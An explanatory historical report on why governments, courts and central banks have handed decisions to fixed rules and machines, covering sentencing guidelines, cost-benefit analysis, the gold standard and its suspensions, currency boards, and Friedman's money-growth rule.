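# When Powerful Decision-Makers Hand Decisions to Automatic Rules and Machines: The Historical Cases

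## What it means to hand a decision to a rule or a machine

Governments, central banks, lenders, stock exchanges and armed forces make many important decisions case by case. Ministers consider whether to raise pensions this year, a loan officer reviews an applicant, and a duty officer judges whether a radar alarm is real. Sometimes the people with these powers give up part of them and let a fixed rule, a formula or a machine decide. Pensions then rise each year in line with consumer prices, and the lender approves loans by credit score. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands, which leaves its leaders very little time for judgment.

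Discretion is the freedom to decide each case on its merits when it arises. An automatic rule is a procedure fixed in advance that turns stated inputs into a decision without fresh judgement, and its trigger is the measured event or value that sets it in motion. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021), an essay on American administrative law, gives an example from 1960, when the Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone who had reached the age of 60 from piloting airline flights because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The trigger was the pilot's 60th birthday, which airlines and inspectors could check without arguing over medical results. But the rule grounded many older pilots whose risk was lower than that of younger colleagues, and it did nothing about younger pilots with bad hearts. Judging each pilot on medical records would have sorted them better,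 but someone would have had to make and defend those judgements.

### A person, a rule or a machine

A government that lets an independent central bank set interest rates transfers the decision to other people, who still use their own judgment. The central bankers study the economy and hear arguments before each meeting, and they can drop last month's view. A government that promises to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price hands the decision to a rule, because nobody is supposed to reconsider each month whether the price still suits the economy.

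Someone exercised judgement over the gold price too, but earlier, when writing the rule. Whoever writes a rule chooses what to measure and where to draw the line for cases that have not yet come up. The same holds for machines. Some only carry out a rule that anyone could read, as a computer would if it checked pilots' birthdays. Others apply patterns extracted from data, and Bell points out that even the head of an agency cannot tell precisely what policy such a machine is applying. An agency that replaces its front-line officials with this kind of system must still manage the data specialists who choose the training data and adjust the model. Leaders without technical training may find these specialists harder to control than the officials who were replaced.

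### Deciding and advising

Some devices decide and others advise. As a workable test, a device decides if its output takes effect without anyone doing anything further, and advises if a person must act on the output first.

The United States Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has used automatic methods both to decide part of a claim and to choose which claims are heard first. The last step in assessing a claim is to determine whether the national economy has enough jobs that the claimant could still do. Officials might once have judged this person by person, but since 1978 the agency has used a grid that decides the question with a yes or a no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. The agency has also developed an algorithm that estimates each claim's chance of success and moves the likely successes to the front of the queue. A judge still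 rules on every claim, so the algorithm determines only who waits longest.

The line between advising and deciding is less clear in practice than on paper. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias, and when nobody overrules the output, the machine is in effect making the decision. Letting officials depart from the output does not reliably solve this problem. According to Bell, there is reason to believe that allowing departures produces no better results than the algorithm alone, and loosely controlled departures can bring back the uneven treatment that the agency adopted the algorithm to end.

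### Four questions

Four questions bring out how any of these arrangements works.

1. Who held the decision before the rule or machine took it over?
2. What is the trigger, and who measures it?
3. Who has an override, meaning a power to stop or change what the rule or machine would do in a single case?
4. What does it take to undo the arrangement?

An override leaves the rule in place for the next case. Some rules also have an escape clause, a condition understood in advance that allows the authorities to suspend the rule and later restore it. The authorities may also go further and amend or repeal the rule. Reclaiming control means taking a decision back in any of these ways.

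American federal sentencing illustrates these questions. Under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a Sentencing Commission wrote Guidelines that turned the facts of a crime and the offender's record into a range of months in prison, and the Act directed judges to sentence within that range. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Booker* (2005) shows how tightly the Guidelines could bind a judge. A jury convicted Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, after hearing that he had 92.5 grams in his duffel bag. The drug statute alone allowed a sentence of ten years to life. On the jury's facts and Booker's record, the Guidelines narrowed this to between 210 and 262 months. The judge then found, on the balance of probabilities, that Booker had possessed a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between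 360 months and life, and Booker received 30 years, about eight years more than the top of the earlier range.

So judges held the decision, and the trigger was a set of facts, some of which the judge alone established. A judge could override the range on finding a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, but the Court observed that in most cases no such circumstance would exist. Undoing the arrangement took a constitutional ruling. The Court held that binding Guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial, because they let a judge's own findings raise the maximum sentence. It added that "merely advisory" guidelines would have raised no such problem. A different majority of the Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory by striking out two provisions, including the one that made them mandatory. The Commission and its ranges stayed. Judges must still consult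 the range, but they may tailor the sentence to the other aims in the statute, and appeal courts review the result for reasonableness.

This report includes sentencing as a contrast, because Congress imposed the Guidelines on judges. A hand-over is voluntary if the people giving up the discretion could lawfully have kept it, even if they were under heavy pressure to give it up. A legislature that ties its own future spending to a formula, for example, acts voluntarily. The distinction matters because it is harder to explain why people would restrain themselves than why Congress would want to restrain judges.

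### Four pressures

Four reasons for handing over a decision come up repeatedly. The first is credibility. People may doubt a promise that its maker will later have good reason to break, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The maker can answer the doubt by commitment, which means giving up the later choice so that others believe the promise or threat now. The second is avoiding blame. Politicians may prefer that an unpopular cut follow from a formula, so that voters cannot trace it to anyone who might have prevented it. The third is speed, which matters where prices or missiles move faster than people can deliberate. The fourth is that an institution handling thousands of cases has to justify its decisions to outsiders who know neither the officials nor the files.

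These pressures should produce different kinds of rules and machines. A rule adopted for credibility should be hard to repeal, because a promise that its maker can easily undo is not convincing. A rule adopted to avoid blame should operate without its makers' visible consent. A system adopted for speed should leave little or no room for overrides, because requiring a person to approve each step brings back the delay. Officials who need to justify their decisions should want criteria that outsiders can read and check. Real cases mix these motives, and the people involved do not always say which one moved them.

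### Porter on distrust and numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts adopt strict quantification when they must justify their decisions to outsiders who distrust them. This reverses the usual assumption that powerful experts use calculation to take over public decisions. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, proposes to define an elite as those "entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest". By that definition, having to follow fixed routines is a sign of a profession's weakness. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis do gain what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", but only because others presume that the rules dictate their results.

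Experts were often unhappy about deciding by rule. In *the greatest number*, a published conversation, Porter and Florin discuss accountants and engineers who would have preferred to make adjustments and exceptions. Sceptical critics left them little room to do this, so they made their decisions "as automatic as possible".

Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, canals and flood defences. Early in the twentieth century, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The congressmen who supervised it wanted projects for their own districts and did not inquire closely. A 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. This test could block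 a project but did not oblige anybody to build one. The Corps did the calculation itself so, like Booker's judge, it was bound by a result that depended on its own findings.

In Porter's account, opposition made the rule binding. Electricity companies saw public dams as creeping socialism, and railways objected to subsidised canals. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these fights, but Porter finds that their questions made agency discretion very hard to defend. Rivalry between agencies weakened that discretion even more. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which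 agency got it, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came to look like the only way to avoid another such fight, although they would reduce each agency's autonomy. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, likewise traces the demand for standardised calculation to constrained political situations of this sort.

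French state engineers had the formulas a century earlier. *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) describes a rule that the engineer Henri Navier devised around 1830. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a canal, *S* the saving on each ton that moves by canal instead of by road, and *n* the tons it carries in a year. The canal pays for itself when it carries *n′* = *C*/*S* tons a year, and above that level the state gains *S* × (*n* − *n′*) a year. In an invented example, a canal that costs 100,000 francs a year and saves 2 francs a ton must carry 50,000 tons a year to break even, and at 60,000 tons it yields a net gain of 20,000 francs. In 1844 Jules Dupuit went further and measured the benefit to users as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, which is still the theoretical basis of cost–benefit analysis.

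French administrators did not accept any of this as a standard for valuing a project or choosing between two. Jiang and Marggraf report that until the end of the nineteenth century, official planning compared costs with revenue and left out wider benefits. France thus had no binding test even though the techniques for one existed. Porter's explanation, according to Hagendijk's review of his book, is that the engineers came under pressure to turn their expert judgement into objective rules, but resisted successfully because they were a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state.

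The comparison supports Porter, though it does not isolate distrust as the cause. An engineering corps in a centralised state presumably has fewer rival agencies as well as more prestige, and the Kings River affair suggests that rivalry was a major cause in America. America had both distrust and divided authority, and a comparison of only two countries cannot separate their effects.

Another objection is that the people who choose a measure are not always the ones bound by it. Desrosières (2014), in *Statistics and Social Critique*, sympathetically restates Porter's idea as the "tool of weakness" and shows workers' movements using statistics against their employers. But he also notes that recent political projects use indicators and benchmarking to control people and make them compete with one another. In those cases strong parties impose numbers on weaker ones. Porter's own examples include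 school administrators who used standardised tests to assert authority over teachers. Distrust is present there too, but the distrustful party picks the measure and someone else has to live by it. Although this objection does not refute Porter, it shows that his theory covers both officials who bind themselves to satisfy critics and superiors who bind their subordinates. Only the former hand over decisions voluntarily. American accountants fall between the two. In the 1920s and 1930s, their leaders argued that the public should rely on professional judgement. They lost, and set up their own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, would not dictate everything to them.

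### Why refusals count

Suppose a historian studies twenty agencies that adopted strict formulas and finds that outsiders distrusted all of them. The historian can infer little about causes without also looking at agencies that kept their discretion. If outsiders distrusted most of those too, distrust cannot explain why only the first group adopted formulas. A list that includes only adopted rules has this selection problem, because the outcome is the same in every case and the list therefore cannot show what causes it.

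Porter's cases are useful because they include groups that resisted pressure to spell out the criteria behind their decisions. Hagendijk points to the British actuaries, who resisted successfully in the nineteenth century, and the American accountants, who tried and failed in the twentieth. French engineers also held out, while the Army Corps gave way. Since all four groups came under pressure, pressure alone can't explain why only some gave in, and the standing of the profession is a more promising explanation. A study of only the accountants and the Corps would have missed this.

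Refusals are harder to find than adoptions, because an adopted rule leaves behind a statute or a manual, while a rejected one may leave only a memo, or nothing. The most informative refusals are those in which somebody seriously proposed a rule and the decision-maker faced real pressure to adopt it and was free to do so. Cases in which someone adopted a rule without such pressure are also useful, since they show that the pressure was not necessary. The search also needs to include rules that people adopted and later dropped, because a survey of only the rules now in force would make these arrangements look more durable than they have been.

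## The gold standard and currency boards

For much of the nineteenth century and the first third of the twentieth, many governments promised to exchange their money for gold at a fixed price. Britain kept to one price from 1717 to 1931, apart from two long interruptions. In the United States an ounce of gold cost $20.67 from 1837 to 1933, with a break for the Civil War. By 1880 most of the large economies had joined, and because each currency was worth a fixed weight of gold, exchange rates between them hardly moved. The leading governments chose this restraint themselves. Several suspended it and later returned to it, and eventually all of them gave it up.

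### How a fixed price limits a government

Economists call the promise convertibility. Anyone may bring gold to the mint and receive coins, or bring banknotes to the bank that issued them and receive gold. Suppose the American government had printed notes to pay for its spending until gold sold for $22 an ounce on the open market. A dealer could have exchanged $20.67 in notes for an ounce of gold and sold it at a profit of $1.33. Dealers would have kept doing this until the gold ran out or the government withdrew the extra notes. A customer's request triggers the exchange, and officials have no say in whether the request is justified.

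Gold also leaves through foreign trade. When prices at home rise, imports become relatively cheap and exports expensive, so the country buys more than it sells and pays the difference in gold. The money supply then falls, sometimes by more than the gold lost. From 1913, as Richardson, Komai and Gou explain in *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, American law required the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the currency it issued. If it held exactly $40 in gold against $100 in notes and someone exchanged a $1 note for gold, the remaining $39 in gold could support only $97.50 in notes, so the Federal Reserve would have had to take another $1.50 out of circulation. It normally held spare gold to avoid this.

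A central bank that was losing gold could also raise its interest rate. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) quotes an explanation of how this worked from the Cunliffe Committee, which advised the British government on returning to gold after the First World War. A higher rate attracted gold from abroad or kept it from leaving. It also discouraged business borrowing, which lowered spending and prices, so imports fell and exports rose. But the bank might have to raise its rate when firms were already failing. A government that wanted to stay on gold could not print money freely to cover a deficit or count on cheap credit in a slump.

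### Why a government would want the limit

The older argument for monetary rules was that officials might misunderstand the economy or serve special interests, so it was safer to bind them. Fischer points out a logical weakness in this argument, which is that a central bank with full discretion can follow a good policy anyway and still change course when it needs to. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a better argument for rules in 1977 with their account of time inconsistency, and Robert Barro and David Gordon worked it out for inflation in 1983.

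Barro (1984) argues in *Rules versus Discretion* that once an invention exists, a government that cares only about present welfare would cancel the patent so that everyone could use the invention cheaply. Inventors can foresee this, so they invent less. A government that wants inventions therefore needs a way to stop itself from cancelling patents later, even though cancelling them will look sensible at the time.

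Inflation has the same structure. Let *π* be the inflation rate in per cent and *πᵉ* the rate that people expected when they agreed wages and made loans. The loss to society is

Loss = (*a*/2) × *π*² − *b* × (*π* − *πᵉ*)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which can stimulate business for a while and reduces the real value of government debt. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, the loss is *π*² − 4(*π* − *πᵉ*). Once people have formed their expectations, each extra point of inflation adds 2*π* to the harm and 4 to the benefit. The government gains by raising inflation until the two are equal, at 2 per cent, whatever people expected.

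| People expect | The government delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 2% | −4 |
| 2% | 2% | 4 |
| 2% | 0% | 8 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking it (a loss of −4, which is a gain) than by keeping it (a loss of 0). People understand this and expect 2 per cent from the start. The government then delivers 2 per cent, because delivering zero would mean a loss of 8. Society ends up with a loss of 4 and no benefit from surprise inflation. A government that could bind itself to zero would have a loss of 0. Nobody in the example is foolish or corrupt, and Barro stresses that even a well-meaning policymaker needs to be bound.

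Reputation can help keep a government to its promise without a formal rule. Suppose that once the government breaks its promise, people expect 2 per cent from then on. The government then gains 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year. It will keep its word if it gives each year's loss more than half the weight of the previous year's, but a government that fears losing a war next month may not. If people forgave after a single year, any government that discounted the future at all would gain by cheating.

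The promise to pay in gold mattered most to lenders. Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that government debt was the main reason some countries kept to gold for so long. A government that has sold bonds is tempted to repay them in money that has lost its value, and a believable promise to pay in gold lets it borrow despite that temptation. In a model of Prescott's that they describe, a government that cannot commit itself to repay always defaults, so nobody buys its bonds and it must balance its budget every year.

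### An exception for war

An absolute promise to stay on gold would be hardest to keep in wartime, when a government most needs to borrow and print money. Bordo and Kydland find that before 1914 the leading countries treated gold as a rule with an escape clause. They would suspend the rule only during a major war and for a limited period afterwards, then return to gold at the old price. Lenders who bought war bonds could therefore expect to receive gold eventually. Outsiders had to be able to check whether the exception applied. Barro warns that people can easily confuse a genuine emergency with cheating, which argues for confining exceptions to well-defined events such as major wars.

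Britain used the escape clause in February 1797. After a run on provincial banks, and with a French invasion threatening, the government allowed the Bank of England to stop paying gold for its notes. The order recommended resuming payments that June, but the war continued, the Bank helped to finance it, and the pound lost value abroad. In 1810 a parliamentary committee urged a return to gold within two years, but the government refused while the war lasted. Peace came in 1815, but the Bank asked for more time as each proposed date approached. Parliament set a timetable in 1819, and by 1821 Britain was back on gold at the old price.

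Bordo and Kydland count the postponements after 1815 as discretion, and so as breaches of the rule, but they give more weight to the eventual return. That is a generous reading of a six-year delay. Still, Parliament did go back to the old price, over the objections of farmers and of Birmingham manufacturers whom falling prices had hurt. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the return of 1821 also helped make lenders willing to buy British bonds a century later. Britain covered 58 per cent of its spending on the French wars with taxes, but only about 32 per cent of its spending on the First World War, and bonds paid for most of the rest.

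The American return to gold was less certain. In 1862 the federal government began paying for the Civil War with paper notes, called greenbacks, that had no set date for conversion into gold. Congress started to withdraw them in 1866, but prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the measure two years later. In 1875 an outgoing Republican Congress passed the Resumption Act by a single vote, which set the return for 1 January 1879. Investors did not believe it at first. Obstfeld and Taylor (2002), in *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard*, show that the price of gold in greenbacks rose early in 1875 and began to fall only later that year. As it fell, the gap between American and British bond yields narrowed by about two percentage points. The country resumed conversion on the date Congress had set.

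Debtors bore much of the cost because falling prices made their debts harder to repay. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain found it easier to return to gold partly because fewer people could vote. In America, more of the people who stood to lose could vote, and opponents of a return at the old price almost won.

France also suspended and resumed convertibility, in 1848–50 and again in 1870–78. During the suspensions it limited its note issue so tightly that the exchange rate stayed close to the old level. But Italy adopted gold in 1865, dropped it the next year, returned in 1883 and left again in 1894. It spent more than half the period before the First World War off gold, although from 1903 its currency again traded near the old rate. According to another version of the study, *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), countries outside the leading group often viewed the rule "more as a desirable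 goal than an operational constraint".

### How automatic the system was

In theory a pure gold standard needs no one to manage it. Britain came closest to writing this theory into law with the Bank Charter Act of 1844, which let the Bank of England issue £14 million in notes not backed by gold and required full backing for the rest. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, this limit threatened to make the panic worse, and each time the Treasury sent the Bank a letter permitting it to exceed the limit. The Bank did so only in 1857. In 1847 and 1866, news of the letter was enough to calm people. Ministers, not the Bank, could therefore override the limit, although the Act did not provide for this.

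The decision on interest rates was never automatic. Central banks were supposed to follow the "rules of the game", which meant tightening credit when gold left and easing it when gold arrived. Fischer calls these rules ill-defined and says central banks did not follow them. In 1931 the Macmillan Committee, an official British inquiry, could not state what they were. Fischer also cites Arthur Bloomfield's study of eleven countries between 1880 and 1914, which found that central banks mostly acted against gold flows instead of reinforcing them. Fischer still judges that the gold standard was closer to a regime of rules than the arrangements of the 1980s were, because central banks under it had one clear objective and, for most of the period, the power to achieve it.

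Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, suggest how central banks could follow the rules loosely while remaining firmly committed to gold. Shipping gold between countries cost money, so an exchange rate could drift a little before a shipment became profitable. A central bank could pursue domestic goals within that narrow band. As long as investors believed that it would defend the band's limits, their trades tended to push the rate back towards the middle.

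Fischer's view and the findings of Bordo and Kydland conflict less than they seem to. Bordo and Kydland define a rule as something that binds a government over time, and they explicitly exclude the older idea of a mechanism that works without human judgement. The gold price was a rule in both senses, since it bound the government and left the clerk at the counter nothing to decide. Setting interest rates took judgement, but the aim was to maintain the gold price.

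The price was also easier to change in some countries than in others. Changing the gold laws in Sweden required two successive parliaments, with an election between them, to pass the same decision. *Bretton Woods and Its Precursors* (Giovannini 1993) reports that in many countries the obligation was in the central bank's statutes. Britain needed only an ordinary act of Parliament.

### Cheaper foreign loans

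Poorer countries competed for capital in London and Paris, and many of their governments believed that lenders saw being on the gold standard as a sign of sound finances. Japan joined the gold standard a few years before its 1904–05 war with Russia, which it financed with foreign loans. If lenders charged lower interest to countries on gold, each country that joined made it harder for the others to stay out.

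Bordo and Rockoff (1995), in *The Gold Standard as a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval"*, compared nine borrowing countries between 1870 and 1914. Those that stayed on gold throughout paid lower interest rates than those with a mixed record, even on bonds payable in gold. Obstfeld and Taylor repeated the comparison with more than twenty countries and added figures on public debt. They put the saving from being on gold before 1914 at 40 to 60 basis points (0.4 to 0.6 percentage points), or £40,000 to £60,000 a year on a loan of £10 million.

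After the war the advantage largely vanished. Countries that returned to gold at the old price in the 1920s saw no significant reduction in the extra interest they paid over British rates, though some that returned at a lower value did. In Argentina, this gap fell by nearly two percentage points between the re-election in 1898 of a president who favoured gold and the end of 1902, but it hardly changed when the country went back to gold in 1927. Obstfeld and Taylor suggest that working-class parties had gained power in the meantime, and that investors no longer trusted governments to defend gold whatever the consequences at home.

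Other economists doubt that the advantage ever existed. Alquist and Chabot (2010), in *Did Adhering to the Gold Standard Reduce the Cost of Capital?*, object that earlier studies compared bonds of different lengths, whose yields would differ anyway. Using more than 55,000 monthly returns on government bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1907, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the bonds of countries off gold and betting against the bonds of countries on it. If lenders had demanded a premium from countries off gold, this strategy should have earned more than its risks justified, but it did not.

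Both findings may be right. A country that is more likely to default must promise a higher yield, but once defaults are counted, its lenders may earn no more on average than they would elsewhere. Countries on gold may therefore have borrowed more cheaply because they were less likely to default, whether or not gold was the reason. Obstfeld and Taylor urge "extreme caution" in reading their estimate as the effect of gold alone, since governments with sound finances found it easier to join the gold standard. Still, governments that believed gold would lower their borrowing costs had a motive to join, even if they were wrong.

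### Governments take the decision back

Britain suspended the gold standard again during the First World War and returned to it in 1925 at the old rate of $4.867 to the pound, after years of painful deflation. This time the standard lasted six years. On 20 September 1931, the Treasury announced in a press notice, reproduced in The National Archives' *Going off gold*, that it had become necessary to suspend the sale of gold "for the time being". The Bank of England (1931) told its correspondents in a confidential telegram the same day that it was "compelled to suspend" sales. The Bank stopped selling before Parliament changed the law. Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates, records that the Chancellor, Philip Snowden, presented the bill the next day as a "temporary" amendment. The UK Parliament's *Gold Standard (Amendment) Act, 1931* freed the Bank from liability for any breach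 of its duty to sell gold after 18 September.

The United States left the gold standard under similar pressure but went further. In March 1933 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could no longer meet demands for gold, and President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. On 20 April he banned gold exports and stopped banks and the Treasury from paying out gold. Many private contracts contained clauses requiring payment in gold or its equivalent, which protected lenders against such a step. On 5 June Congress cancelled those clauses, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation. From October the government bought gold at rising prices to push up the prices of wheat and cotton. By early 1934 the official price was $35 an ounce, so the dollar had lost about 41 per cent of its value in gold.

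Bordo and Kydland class this as a clear case of discretion, because there was no war and Roosevelt did not intend to return to $20.67. Barro took it as proof of how little a law protected people who had relied on gold. As in the worked example, Roosevelt broke the promise to benefit from a surprise. But prices had been falling for years, and he was trying to bring them back to their 1926 level.

Most economic historians think that leaving gold helped countries recover in the 1930s. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared how far European currencies had fallen against gold by 1935 with how far industrial production had recovered. Britain and the Scandinavian countries, which devalued early, had grown much faster than France, the Netherlands and Belgium, which held on to gold and in 1935 still produced less than in 1929. The paper's fitted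 line for these countries puts production in 1935 at about 85 per cent of its 1929 level for a country that kept its old gold price, and at about 113 per cent for one that devalued by 41 per cent, as Britain had.

Eichengreen and Sachs argue that devaluation led to recovery, rather than recovery making it easier to devalue. They point out that devaluation came first in every case, and that the fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can hardly have forced them off it. They add that a country's attachment to gold in the 1930s depended largely on its experience in the 1920s. The French had lived through a collapse of the franc and would not consider devaluing until 1936. In *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2024) used monthly and quarterly data for 27 countries and found that people expected more inflation after their country left gold. The American Economic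 Association's summary of their work, *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), notes that output went on falling for a time in several countries. But after further statistical tests, Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke concluded that leaving gold had lowered real interest rates (rates adjusted for expected inflation) and so led to recovery.

Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, also found that countries still on gold made more use of tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls. These countries could not let their currencies fall, so they used such restrictions to cut spending on imports.

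After the Second World War a weaker link to gold survived under the Bretton Woods system. Other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised foreign governments, though not its own citizens, gold at $35 an ounce. In the 1960s foreigners came to hold more dollars than the United States had gold to cover. *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls* (Ghizoni) describes efforts to preserve the link. The Federal Reserve arranged currency swaps so that foreign central banks would not ask for gold, and eight central banks pooled their reserves to hold down the market price of gold, until the pool collapsed in 1968. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon met fifteen advisers at Camp David over a weekend and, on the Sunday evening, ended the exchange of dollars for gold. His *Address to the Nation Outlining a New Economic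 Policy* (Nixon, 1971) described this suspension, too, as "temporary". The last official links ended in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of the Gold Standard in the United States* (2011).

Britain's suspension of 1797 was also meant to be temporary, and it did eventually end. Giovannini argues that leaving a fixed rate counts as using an escape clause only if the public can reasonably expect a return once known conditions are met. The end of a war is such a condition because everyone can see it. In 1931 and 1971 the governments were escaping the demands of maintaining the fixed rate itself, which no event was going to remove.

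### Currency boards

A currency board makes a stricter version of the same promise, with a foreign currency in place of gold. It issues local money only against foreign currency in its reserve, and exchanges one for the other at a fixed rate on demand. With full backing, it can redeem every note, which the Federal Reserve could not have done with its 40 per cent gold backing. But it cannot lend to the government or create money to rescue banks. The reserve also does not cover bank deposits, which are much larger than the stock of notes.

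Argentina adopted an arrangement of this kind in 1991, after bouts of hyperinflation. A law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves, though some of the backing could be the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. Inflation fell to almost nothing within a few years. Because people and firms trusted the law, they signed contracts and took out loans in dollars. Then the dollar rose, and in 1999 Brazil, a major trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentina could regain competitiveness only through lower wages and prices, and the economy shrank year after year.

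In December 2001 Argentine depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government restricted withdrawals. Riots followed, the president resigned and the state stopped paying its debts. Argentina's Congress abandoned the fixed rate in January 2002. Within months the peso had lost about 70 per cent of its value against the dollar, and output fell by about 11 per cent that year. The government converted most dollar loans at one peso to the dollar and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos, overriding private contracts much as the US Congress had in 1933.

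Obstfeld and Taylor cite the collapse of Argentina's dollar peg, after ten years of parity, as a sign that credibility is now hard to gain, even with one of the harder kinds of fixed rate. Dollar contracts had made leaving the peg very expensive, which should have made the promise to keep it more believable. When the government had to leave anyway, the public bore the expense. The exit did not cause all of the damage, since the recession had begun in 1998 and growth returned soon after the devaluation.

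Hong Kong's board has lasted far longer. In October 1983, when talks about the territory's return to China had set off a flight from its currency, the government fixed the exchange rate at HK$7.80 to the US dollar. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, speculators sold Hong Kong dollars, local money became scarce, and the overnight interest rate briefly reached 280 per cent. The exchange rate held, and several years of falling prices followed. The authorities also acted outside the automatic mechanism in August 1998, when they bought large amounts of shares to defeat speculators. They could afford this because Hong Kong had big reserves and very little public debt, while Argentina owed more dollars than it could repay.

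Since 2005 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has been committed to selling Hong Kong dollars at 7.75 to the US dollar and buying them at 7.85. In May 2025, heavy demand pushed the currency to 7.75, and the Authority had to create Hong Kong dollars to meet it. Local interest rates dropped sharply, and investors moved their money into US dollars for a better return. By late June the currency had fallen to 7.85, and the Authority was buying it back.

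## Formulas for setting interest rates and money growth

After the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, no fixed gold price limited how much money the Federal Reserve could create. Its Federal Open Market Committee decides at regular meetings how expensive credit should be. Economists have proposed formulas to replace or at least check the committee's judgement. The committee regularly consults several of them but has never agreed to follow one. It came closest between 1979 and 1982, when it set a path for bank reserves and let interest rates move in response.

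### Friedman's rule and the computer

The economist Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at the same rate every year. Money growth plus the growth of velocity (how often the average dollar is spent in a year) roughly equals inflation plus the growth of real output. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity is steady, money growth of 3 per cent keeps prices stable, while money growth of 8 per cent produces inflation of 5 per cent. Under Friedman's rule, the central bank measures the money supply and makes it grow at the set rate whatever the state of the economy, so nobody has to forecast recessions.

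Friedman's first plan, from 1948, was also automatic, but it responded to the economy. As Fischer describes it, the government would keep spending and tax rates roughly constant and cover any deficit by creating money. Tax revenue falls in a slump, so the money supply would then grow faster. Friedman later worried that money affects spending only after a long and unpredictable delay, so that a stimulus meant for a slump might feed the next boom. Lothian and Tavlas (2016) trace his change of mind to his research with Anna Schwartz between 1948 and 1958, which led him to see money as the main force behind booms and slumps. He concluded that a fixed growth rate would stop central bankers from adding shocks of their own.

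The weak point was velocity, which falls when people hold more money and spend less of it. The same quantity of money then supports less spending. Henry Simons, an earlier Chicago advocate of monetary rules, saw this danger in 1936 and preferred to have the central bank stabilise the price level. Walter Heller, who had advised President Kennedy, made a broader objection in a debate with Friedman: "let's not lock the steering gear into place" when the road ahead is sure to twist (quoted in Hetzel, *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*).

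In a talk to members of Congress, which a Republican research committee published in *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) asked his audience to suppose that the Federal Reserve had adopted 3 per cent money growth twenty years earlier. He thought that the country would have avoided inflation, but that nobody would have ranked the Federal Reserve's chairman as the second most important person in America. The Federal Reserve would have been a modest accounting agency, he said, and "you might as well replace it with a computer". He argued that officials had rejected his advice because a rule that made them unimportant was against their interests, so they easily persuaded themselves that it was bad for the country.

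By 1984 Friedman wanted a stricter rule, a constitutional amendment to freeze the total of banknotes and bank reserves, after which he thought the country would not need a Federal Reserve. But he returned to the idea of a computer in one of his last interviews. *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw 2007) quotes his answer when asked whether a computer should run monetary policy. Friedman said yes, if the program produced steady money growth of about 3 to 5 per cent a year. He conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better than the fixed rate, but thought such occasions "would be rare".

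### Reserves in place of interest rates

The Federal Reserve usually works through the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight. In the 1970s its policy committee moved this rate in small steps. Between January and August 1979 the rate rose from about 10 to about 10⅝ per cent, while inflation kept rising. On 18 September the Federal Reserve's Board approved an increase in the rate it charges banks by only four votes to three. Investors took the split as a sign that the Federal Reserve would not raise rates much further. Paul Volcker, who had become chairman in August, then pressed for a different method, and the committee adopted it on 6 October.

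The new method controlled deposits through the reserves that banks had to hold against them. Suppose banks must hold $10 for every $100 of deposits, and the committee wants deposits of $1,000 billion. It supplies $100 billion in reserves. If deposits grow to $1,020 billion, banks need $102 billion. They either borrow the missing $2 billion from the Federal Reserve or compete for the existing reserves, which pushes up the federal funds rate. More expensive credit then slows lending and deposit growth. In practice the committee also allowed for some borrowing from the start, so it targeted the reserves that banks had not borrowed from the Federal Reserve.

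Money growth triggered changes in the federal funds rate between meetings, without a vote. But the committee still chose the money targets and the amount of borrowing to allow for. It also set a band for the rate, and in October it widened that band from half a percentage point to four points. When the rate went above the band, the committee usually left policy unchanged, partly to show markets that it was no longer steering interest rates. Nancy Teeters, a member, complained that the committee was less relaxed when the rate fell.

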